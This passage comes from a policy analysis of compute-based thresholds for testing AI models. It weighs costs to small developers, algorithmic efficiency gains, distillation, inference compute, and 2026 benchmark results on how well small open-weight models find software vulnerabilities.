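Open-weight developers range from a hobbyist fine-tuning a model on one rented chip to some of the largest technology companies in the world, so no single compute figure is typical of them. Nous Research, which Appenzeller and Perault mention, needs little compute to fine-tune Meta's Llama models. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

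Developers of open-source models mainly argue that they earn nothing from downloads. A company that sells access to its model can spread the cost of testing over its customers, while a developer who gives a model away must fund testing some other way. They can also argue that openness partly substitutes for an evaluation, because outside researchers can examine the model without permission. The AI Act partly reflects this reasoning by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they are in the systemic-risk class.

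A developer can have plenty of money without earning revenue from its models. Meta gives Llama away and makes its money from advertising, and Alibaba sells the cloud computing on which its customers run its models. Bommasani and colleagues' list of leading models for March 2025 includes three whose weights were free to download: Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Alibaba and Meta are giant companies, and DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a wealthy hedge fund.

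All three models were also below 10^25 FLOP, at least before reinforcement learning. Llama 3.3 matches Apertus in size and roughly in training data, so its total is also about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token. Only the parameters in use require compute, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In that month, a threshold of 10^25 would have exempted the strongest open-weight models on the list from testing, although none of their developers were volunteers with few resources.

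The claim is also weak because nobody can recall an open-weight model. If a company discovers after release that its hosted model helps people build weapons, it can add a filter or switch the model off. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can keep their copies and train the safeguards away. A test before release is then the last one that can change the outcome, so the case for testing is stronger for an open-weight model than for a hosted model of equal ability. The sections on efficient training and on the 2026 security tests cover how much open-weight models can do.

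When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) pointed out that US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release of open weights. A US testing requirement would apply to American open-weight developers such as Meta, while their users could download a similar model from abroad. This limits what the requirement can prevent, but it does not affect whether Meta can afford the tests.

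### What a run of 10^25 FLOP costs now

As computing gets cheaper, developers with less money can cross a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at $7 million. If the price of computing has halved in two years, in line with the estimate they cite, the same run costs about $3.5 million in late 2026.

A more cautious calculation gives a higher cost of about $10 million. It assumes that an H100 runs at half its peak speed, which means 10^25 operations take 5.6 million chip-hours, and uses Heim and Koessler's rental price of $1.80 an hour. Every extra dollar on the hourly price adds $5.6 million. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but heavy demand can keep rents high. A reasonable range for the final training run is therefore $3.5 million to $10 million, excluding staff and experiments.

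Testing doesn't get cheaper as fast as computing does, because much of its cost is specialists' time. The Future Society's figure of €1 million for compliance would be roughly a tenth to a third of the cost of the final training run today. If the price of computing keeps halving every two years from its 2024 level, a run of 10^25 FLOP will cost under $0.9 million in 2030, less than compliance. A threshold that once applied only to companies like Google would then apply to a startup with a modest first round of funding, and so burden the small firms its defenders wanted to spare.

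### How many models are above the lines

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. They then forecast the totals for the end of 2028.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
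| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Their method starts from money and chips rather than a direct count of models. They project that the total compute used for AI worldwide will grow about 4.1 times a year at the median. That figure is a weighted average of one analyst's detailed projection (3.4 times) and the growth observed from 2017 to 2023 (6.3 times). They assume that 40% of the total goes to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years.

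When each model in a group uses ten times as much training compute, the group as a whole has fairly consistently used about ten times as much too. Each tenfold band of training compute therefore contains a similar number of notable models, and lowering a threshold by a factor of ten adds roughly one more band. The two median forecasts fit this, since 165 is about twice 81.

Interpolating between the April 2025 counts and the median forecasts at a steady growth rate gives an estimate of about 65 models above 10^25 FLOP and about 11 above 10^26 in December 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, published that month, puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. That is 20 times Gemini Ultra's training compute after three years, or growth of about 2.7 times a year. This is slower than the historical rate of 4 to 5 times a year that Kumar and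 Manning cite, which would have produced leading models of 3 × 10^27 FLOP or more.

If the rough figure is right, growth in the largest runs may have slowed, but this doesn't show that the forecast is too high. Companies may be spending the difference on more medium-sized models, which would raise the number of models above 10^25. Or they may be spending it on experiments and on running models for customers, without adding to that number.

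The counts also miss more of the smaller models, because Epoch AI's database includes only notable ones, such as those that cost over $1 million to train or have over a million monthly users. On the other hand, the counts may be too high for the EU, which doesn't regulate models available only in China and may not count image and video generators as general-purpose models. There are also fewer companies than models, since one company may release several models a year.

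Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train at the largest scales, and they name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. In their model, the largest run of a year may use from 5% to 50% of that year's training compute. At 50%, no more than two developers could train a model of that size, compared with as many as twenty at 5%. The premise that a compute threshold covers only a few rich companies is therefore much safer if the share is 50%.

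### Raising the line or tying it to the largest run

The simplest remedy is for regulators to raise the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold of 10^25 in either direction. How fast it should rise depends on its purpose. To keep the price of a training run at the threshold constant, the Commission would have to double the threshold about every two years, from 10^25 in 2024 to 2 × 10^25 in 2026. To keep the threshold at a constant fraction of the compute used to train the leading models, it would have to multiply it by nearly three each year at the recent pace of growth, or by four or five at the historical pace.

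Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number stays stable because the threshold rises with the largest run, whereas the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows every year. The largest runs now use about 10^27 FLOP, so this threshold would currently be about 10^26 FLOP, which is already California's threshold.

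If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, a regulator could plan its staffing around a stable number of developers, and a startup with a model of 10^25 FLOP would have no duties. But developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold. One enormous run would also exempt every rival below a tenth of its size, including those whose models had been dangerous enough to test the week before.

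The threshold is meant both to exempt small developers and to identify dangerous models, and these purposes may require opposite changes. It should rise as compute gets cheaper so that small developers stay exempt, but it may have to fall to catch dangerous models, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. A model that could help with a cyberattack in 2025 can still do so after someone trains a bigger one. Society's defences may improve, which would justify raising the threshold somewhat, but the size of that increase can't be worked out from the price of chips.

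### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Sacks has long accused Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of using safety law against its competitors. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A year later, the argument focused on a specific number.

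On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Sacks replied on X the next day in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to the excerpts in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, Sacks objected that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the training compute of the leading models, EconoTimes reported. He argued that the costs would therefore reach smaller firms and independent developers, and that larger companies could absorb them more easily.

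A training run of 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023 but is now a hundredth the size of a frontier run. Under the rule that each tenfold range of compute contains about the same number of models, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover roughly twice as many new models a year as one of 10^26. Whether those extra models belong to small companies depends on what else the bill requires.

Anthropic (2026) published the ideas behind the bill in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework's duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that has raised billions but doesn't yet sell anything. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

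A startup with a model of 10^25 FLOP and $50 million in revenue would have no duties under that framework, and neither would an independent developer. Newcomer, a publication about startups and venture capital, quoted the two conditions and described the covered companies as "not exactly mom-and-pop". If the bill keeps both conditions, Sacks's objection fails for small firms in the near term. The objection would be stronger against a bill with two tiers like California's law, whose lighter duties have no revenue condition.

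Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's fullest public response to criticism of its draft bill, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described the draft as the framework's ideas put into legislative language, which suggests that the size conditions remain. But he mainly addressed subjects such as overriding state law and the government's power to block a model, in answer to critics who thought the bill too weak. The risk thresholds he defended concern how much harm a model might do, not the compute used to train it.

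Amodei had replied to the general charge of regulatory capture in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Anthropic also praised California's law for exempting startups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. These statements are consistent with the June framework, though Anthropic has as clear a commercial interest as a16z.

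Sacks's word "eventually" is the most defensible part of his case. As compute gets cheaper, almost every serious developer will pass 10^25 FLOP. Only the revenue condition would then separate small developers from large ones, and successful AI companies can reach $500 million in revenue very quickly. Cursor reported passing $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025, less than four years after it was founded. By that stage a firm is large enough to pay for testing, however young it is. Sacks's objection is stronger against the EU, whose 10^25 threshold has no revenue condition.

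Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that it sets no standards or licensing for outside evaluators. The article quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If Bullock is right, the bill would cost smaller developers less than Sacks fears, because the tests would be cheap and undemanding. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a laboratory could pay its own evaluator, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

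### Exempting developers by their own size

A law meant to spare small developers could measure a developer's staff, revenue or spending instead of its model's training compute. This would classify Inflection and Alibaba as most people would expect, at least if the law counted money rather than employees. It would also keep working as compute got cheaper.

DeepSeek is the main counterexample. Bommasani and colleagues include its R1 among the leading models of March 2025, alongside models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek at the time had a small staff compared with those companies and gave its best models away. An exemption for developers with few employees or little revenue could have excused one of the most capable models in existence, which nobody could have withdrawn after its release. Developer size is therefore a poor measure of which models need testing, although it is a good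 measure of who can pay for it. The California report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises legislators to decide what a rule is for before choosing the measure.

Combining the two measures doesn't solve this. If a law covers only developers above both a compute line and a revenue line, as Anthropic's framework would, a developer is exempt if it is below either one. DeepSeek's R1 would have been exempt on compute alone, whatever the company earned. A law that covered developers above either line would include Alibaba's small models and Inflection's large one, but still not R1 if DeepSeek's revenue was low. It would also bring back the burden on startups that the revenue line was meant to remove.

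Anthropic concedes in its framework that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Such a threshold would distinguish R1 from a harmless model of the same size, which a threshold based on compute or revenue cannot do. But someone would have to test both models first, which is why Transformer objects to regulating by actual risk.

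## Whether general-purpose models trained with little compute can be dangerous

New capabilities in general-purpose models have mostly appeared first in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and models below that line have then caught up, sometimes within months. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today may take only 10^24 in a few years. Defenders of the exemption expect models below the threshold to be too weak to need testing. They assume both that new dangerous capabilities appear first in the most heavily trained models and that models below the threshold stay harmless, but the second assumption could be false even if the first is true.

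### DeepSeek's models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table compares these scores with estimates of training compute for some OpenAI and DeepSeek models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
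| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |

DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, outscored it with less than a sixth of the training compute. R1 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, given that each score is uncertain by several points, though OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with roughly a hundred times as much compute. All three DeepSeek models in the table used less than half of the EU's compute threshold. The scores measure general ability rather than danger, but a model that is better at coding and science is usually better at their harmful uses too.

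DeepSeek used more compute for its next generation. Its V4-Pro model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the amount of pre-training data as 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3% below the EU's threshold and excludes any reinforcement learning or other later training, so the total may well be above it. Since the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, a developer this close could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold. DeepSeek says V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best closed models. A smaller version, V4-Flash, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

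### Where new capabilities first appear

The claim about first appearance holds up fairly well at 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each led the index when they came out, and Epoch AI estimates that all four were trained with more compute than that. It has no estimates for several other leaders, including OpenAI's o1 and o3.

But the model with the most training compute isn't always the most capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If the speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, the leading model of August 2025 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is now California's threshold. A threshold set close to the largest training runs can therefore fail to cover even the first model with a new capability.

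The claim about harmlessness is much weaker, because better training methods, distillation and inference compute all allow smaller training runs to produce capable models.

### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. They improve the design of the model, balance its size better against the amount of data, and select better data. If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, then t months after the capability first becomes possible, it takes

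C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is the compute needed at the start. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which put h at about 8 months. A tenfold fall then takes 8 × log2(10), or about 27 months. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 fit this estimate closely, since a 6.4-fold fall in 21 months also gives a halving time of 8 months. But V3 was the better model, so the true pace between them was faster.

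More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same, capability rose on average by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The leading models were gaining about 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. The compute needed for a fixed capability was therefore falling by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The uncertainty range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

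Anson Ho, who led that study, gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His estimate includes improvements in the later stages of training, which the older estimates mostly left out. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

The relevant speed for an exemption is how quickly other developers can reach an existing capability with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures this directly by tracking the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to preserve the option of restraining AI development.) The paper finds that this minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average factor of about 60.

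| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

MIRI's figures are the least reliable in the table. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability ranged from 2-fold at one level to about 30,000-fold at another, which suggests that a few unusual models strongly affect the average. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so newer models may look better than they are. But one of the main critics expected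 the compute needed to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year.

Small developers may benefit less than these rates suggest for another reason. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If so, a developer with a small compute budget would gain less from the same methods than one with a large budget. But these experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and a model just below the EU's threshold, though small compared with the leading models, uses millions of times more than that.

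These rates determine how long a threshold can work. If a capability first appears at C0 and the threshold is T, exempt models could reach it after

t = h × log2(C0 / T)

The largest training runs now use about 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous capability appeared at that scale and needed all of that compute. At the rate estimated in 2024, the compute required would fall to California's threshold in 27 months and to the EU's in 53. At Ho's rate, a tenfold fall each year, it would take 12 and 24 months. Raising the threshold to spare small developers would shorten these periods.

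A regulator could instead keep lowering the threshold so that it always marked the same level of capability. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would have fallen to 1.25 × 10^24 by mid-2026 at the slowest rate in the table, or to 10^23 at Ho's rate. At the prices in the previous section, the final training run for a model of 10^23 FLOP now costs between $35,000 and $100,000. A threshold that low would apply to many university groups and most startups that train their own models.

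### Distillation

In distillation, a developer uses a strong model (the teacher) to answer many questions, often with the reasoning spelled out, and trains a smaller model (the student) to produce similar answers. The student learns from worked solutions without repeating the long trial and error that produced them.

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to imitate its own model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. R1 scored 79.8%, the imitator with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

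Distillation accounts for very little of the compute used to make the 32-billion-parameter student. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough. Generating each token takes about two operations for each of R1's 37 billion active parameters, so generating all of them takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the student on them takes about 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9), or 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Alibaba had already used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, so distillation added about 0.03%. The student's total does not include the compute used to train R1.

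There are good reasons not to count a teacher model's compute toward the students trained on its answers. One teacher can have hundreds of students, so the same operations would be counted hundreds of times. A developer who buys answers from a closed model usually doesn't know how much compute went into it. Counting the teacher's compute would also put a student with 1.5 billion parameters above every current threshold if its teacher was, however little the student had learned. But leaving it out means the student's total omits much of the computation that made it capable.

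DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of DeepSeek-V4 for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one final model. V4-Pro's pre-training compute was only 3% below the EU's threshold, so counting the specialists' training as well could put the model over it and give DeepSeek systemic-risk duties.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a model with broad abilities by a factor of several, and potentially by far more for a narrow model. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. This limit is only partly reassuring for safety, because someone who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need a model that is also good at law and poetry.

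In distillation, the teacher's developer has some control over what students learn. A company that sells access to its model can make it refuse questions about weapons, so students learn less about them, and it can keep its most dangerous models private. These limits are harder to enforce. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 example needs.

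### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. A developer can improve a model's performance by increasing its inference compute, without further training.

One method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, so that it can break a problem into steps and correct its mistakes. R1 works this way and GPT-4.5 doesn't, which is part of the reason R1 could match it after so much less training. Another method is to make many attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

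1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, because they either gain access or don't. But someone with 50 different protocols for growing a virus would have to test them in a laboratory to find out which one works.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a common pattern in which each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Each further gain therefore takes more compute than the last, but the starting amount is very small. V4-Flash uses about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per token, so an attack that takes 50 million tokens needs about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or one two-millionth of the compute used to train the model. *The Price of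 Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods alone make a given level of performance about three times cheaper to run each year.

Training thresholds don't count inference compute, which is used to run a model after it has been trained. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor Biden's executive order attaches any duty to it. The paper suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. It doesn't measure this ratio, which would certainly vary by task.

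DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash with about a quarter of the compute it used for V4-Pro, but with a larger budget for reasoning, V4-Flash did about as well on reasoning tests. It still knew fewer facts and did worse on the hardest agent tasks. Thinking for longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so inference compute is probably a better substitute for training in mathematics or hacking than in subjects that depend on obscure knowledge. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that if dangerous uses need very large amounts of inference compute, they may be possible only in big data centers, where governments could monitor them.

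### Fraud and disinformation with small models

Small models can already cause some kinds of harm. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied how small such models can be. He collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. The model size needed to score an average of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. The sources he cites suggest the data run to about May 2025.

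He then estimated how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need to run a campaign with models of under 30 billion parameters. He used real cases, including a business email scam that cost a company millions of dollars and a network of automated accounts that sent 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit. He divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computing needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center chip. Because the details of a campaign can vary, he ran simulations over a range of assumptions. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest estimate for every campaign, and someone could buy all ten on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

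Puri measured the size of models and the cost of running them, not training compute. A tenfold fall in size doesn't imply a tenfold fall in training compute, because a developer can make a small model more capable by training it on much more data, which takes more compute. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, from July 2024, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Llama 2-70B, from July 2023. The newer model was almost nine times smaller, but Meta used about 50% more compute to train it.

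The simulations also show only that someone could generate the material cheaply. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully, though he cites experiments in which people found small models' output persuasive or hard to recognize as fake. The harms in his study (scams, sextortion, cloned voices, propaganda) are serious, but capability evaluations mainly concern mass-casualty attacks.

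His results are awkward for both critics and defenders of the exemption. Commercial and academic projects, such as predicting protein structures, needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much useful work. Capability testing wouldn't help much either, because it would only confirm that a model can write a convincing email, which almost any modern language model can do.

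Some harms depend even less on what a model can do. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) gives the example of a simple algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to look for benefits fraud. It discriminated against minorities and low-income families, and the resulting debt collection was followed by family separations and suicides. This is a strong reason to regulate how governments use algorithms, but the algorithm would have passed a test for dangerous capabilities.

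### Hooker's critique and the early-warning reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made an influential case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarizes it, she called them shortsighted because they don't account for improvements made at inference time and depend on a stable relationship between training compute and capability, which the evidence doesn't support. She also argued that risk doesn't always rise with compute. Van der Geest makes a similar argument, citing DeepSeek's R1.

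DeepSeek's results since then mostly support Hooker's critique. The level of capability reached with a given amount of training compute has kept changing, and R1 matched a model trained with a hundred times more compute. But her critique doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose steadily with compute within each Llama family, and V4-Pro is better than V4-Flash at the hardest tasks. Epoch AI still considers compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Among models from the same period, those trained with more compute are usually more capable, and the defenders' claim about first appearance requires only this rough pattern.

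Defenders of the exemption can accept that dangerous capabilities will spread to small models and still prefer to test only the large ones. If regulators test the first model with a dangerous capability, they learn about the danger before smaller developers can reproduce the capability. Software companies can use that time to fix the flaws the model can find, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders more carefully. By the time an exempt model has the same capability, it should be less dangerous.

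This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how long the warning lasts. The formula above gives years at the slower rates, but the actual intervals have sometimes been much shorter. OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024, and R1 came close to matching it 46 days later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. If both figures are right, the compute needed for roughly this level of capability fell tenfold in less than two months, or in about four months counting from the o1 preview in September.

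The difference arises mainly because the formula starts from the least compute that could produce the capability, and the first developer to produce it has often used much more. Other developers then know that the capability is possible and have some idea of how to achieve it. For example, OpenAI's success with reasoning models was itself useful information for DeepSeek.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Some of these open models may have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the lag for exempt models could be longer. Four months is enough time to fix a particular piece of software, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or develop a vaccine. The warning is useful only if the tests detect the capability and the company reports it to people who can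 act on it.

### Testing a model when similar ones are already available

If a startup is about to release a small open-weight model that can help someone break into computer networks, the value of testing it depends on what attackers can already download.

If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the test would achieve little. The startup might find that its model is dangerous and decide not to release it, but attackers would use the older one. Defenders would still learn from the result what attackers can do, but a public body could find that out by testing the older model once, without requiring every new developer to repeat the work.

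It can be hard to know whether two models are equivalent. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their general scores predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. Two models with the same overall score could differ just as much in their knowledge of viruses. A new model might also be much cheaper to run, or small enough for a laptop, which would let more people use the capability. A short comparison with the best available open model would reveal many of these differences and cost far less than a full evaluation.

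The case for testing a small model is much stronger if the only equally capable models are closed. OpenAI has shut down the accounts of several groups that were using its models for cyberattacks, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. A small open-weight model that is no more capable than closed models may still be the first of its kind that attackers can use without supervision.

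R1 was in roughly this position in January 2025, when its closest rivals were closed models. V4-Pro nearly repeated this in 2026, since DeepSeek described it as the best open model yet and its pre-training compute was just below the threshold. If either model had been able to give serious help with an attack, testing it would still have been useful even if OpenAI's tests had given an early warning.

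Only a small number of the more than 5,000 open models in Puri's data can have been the most capable available when they came out.

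## What small open-weight models achieved in security tests in 2026

Small open-weight models can recognize some of the software flaws that Anthropic's best hacking model found, if someone first narrows down where to look. There is much less evidence that they can turn a flaw into a working attack. Several groups tested this in 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave access only to organizations that would use it to secure important software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* puts the number of organizations with access at roughly fifty.

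Anthropic was worried about Mythos's ability to find flaws that people had overlooked for decades and to build exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Mythos built 181 exploits from one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous best model had built two. If models trained with far less compute could do the same, a threshold that exempts them from testing would be hard to defend.

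### AISLE's test of eight cheaper models

AISLE, a company of a few dozen people in Prague, sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. Within two days of the announcement, its founder, Fort, had tested cheaper models on two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes cutting out the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained each flaw and giving it to eight models, with some explanation of what the code did. Each model answered a single request, without using tools or running any code.

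All eight models found the flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 17 years in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The other flaw was subtler. It was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, a similar system, and Fort's grades ranged from A+ to F. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem and proposed nearly the same fix that OpenBSD's developers had made. Moonshot's Kimi K2 worked out most of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

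Fort's prompts sometimes hinted at the kind of mistake to look for, and he acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what these models would find by themselves. A reader then found that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw when given the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort repeated the test with more models, running most of them three times, and only gpt-oss-120b identified the repaired code as safe every time. Kimi K2, DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss-20b were wrong in all three runs.

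This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result considerably, since a model that reports a flaw in everything it reads will never miss one. The models described the real flaw correctly when it was there, so they weren't just guessing. But someone using them on a large program would have to sort through a huge number of false alarms.

### Semgrep's reply

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, published a reply, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), on April 17. Semgrep tested three leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that it classed as open-source (a later version of R1, and Qwen 3.6 Plus) on the same two flaws. It ran each model eight times on each task, giving it the whole file containing the flaw and asking it to find the vulnerability, with no hint about where it was.

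None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight of its runs but made it the main finding only once, and Opus 4.6 missed it every time.

Results improved when Semgrep gave the models only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it worked in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in six. R1 sometimes described the OpenBSD flaw accurately but then concluded that the code was safe.

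So a large part of the work in AISLE's test was choosing the right function, which Fort had done for the models. In Semgrep's experiment, the large closed models failed on whole files too, so it doesn't show that small models are worse than large ones. If anything, it suggests a gap between Mythos and everything else on the market in April. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic ran many copies of Mythos with tools and then filtered the results.

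Open-weight models did better in Semgrep's later tests, which covered a different kind of flaw that lets one user reach another user's data. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the open-weight GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 39% on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are right. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 32%. Semgrep then tested Mythos on flaws of this kind in August. According to Evans, Paxton-Fear and colleagues, in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, 80% of its reports were right, but it found only 20 of 144 confirmed flaws, which works out at about 24% on the combined measure.

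### A scanner that reads every file

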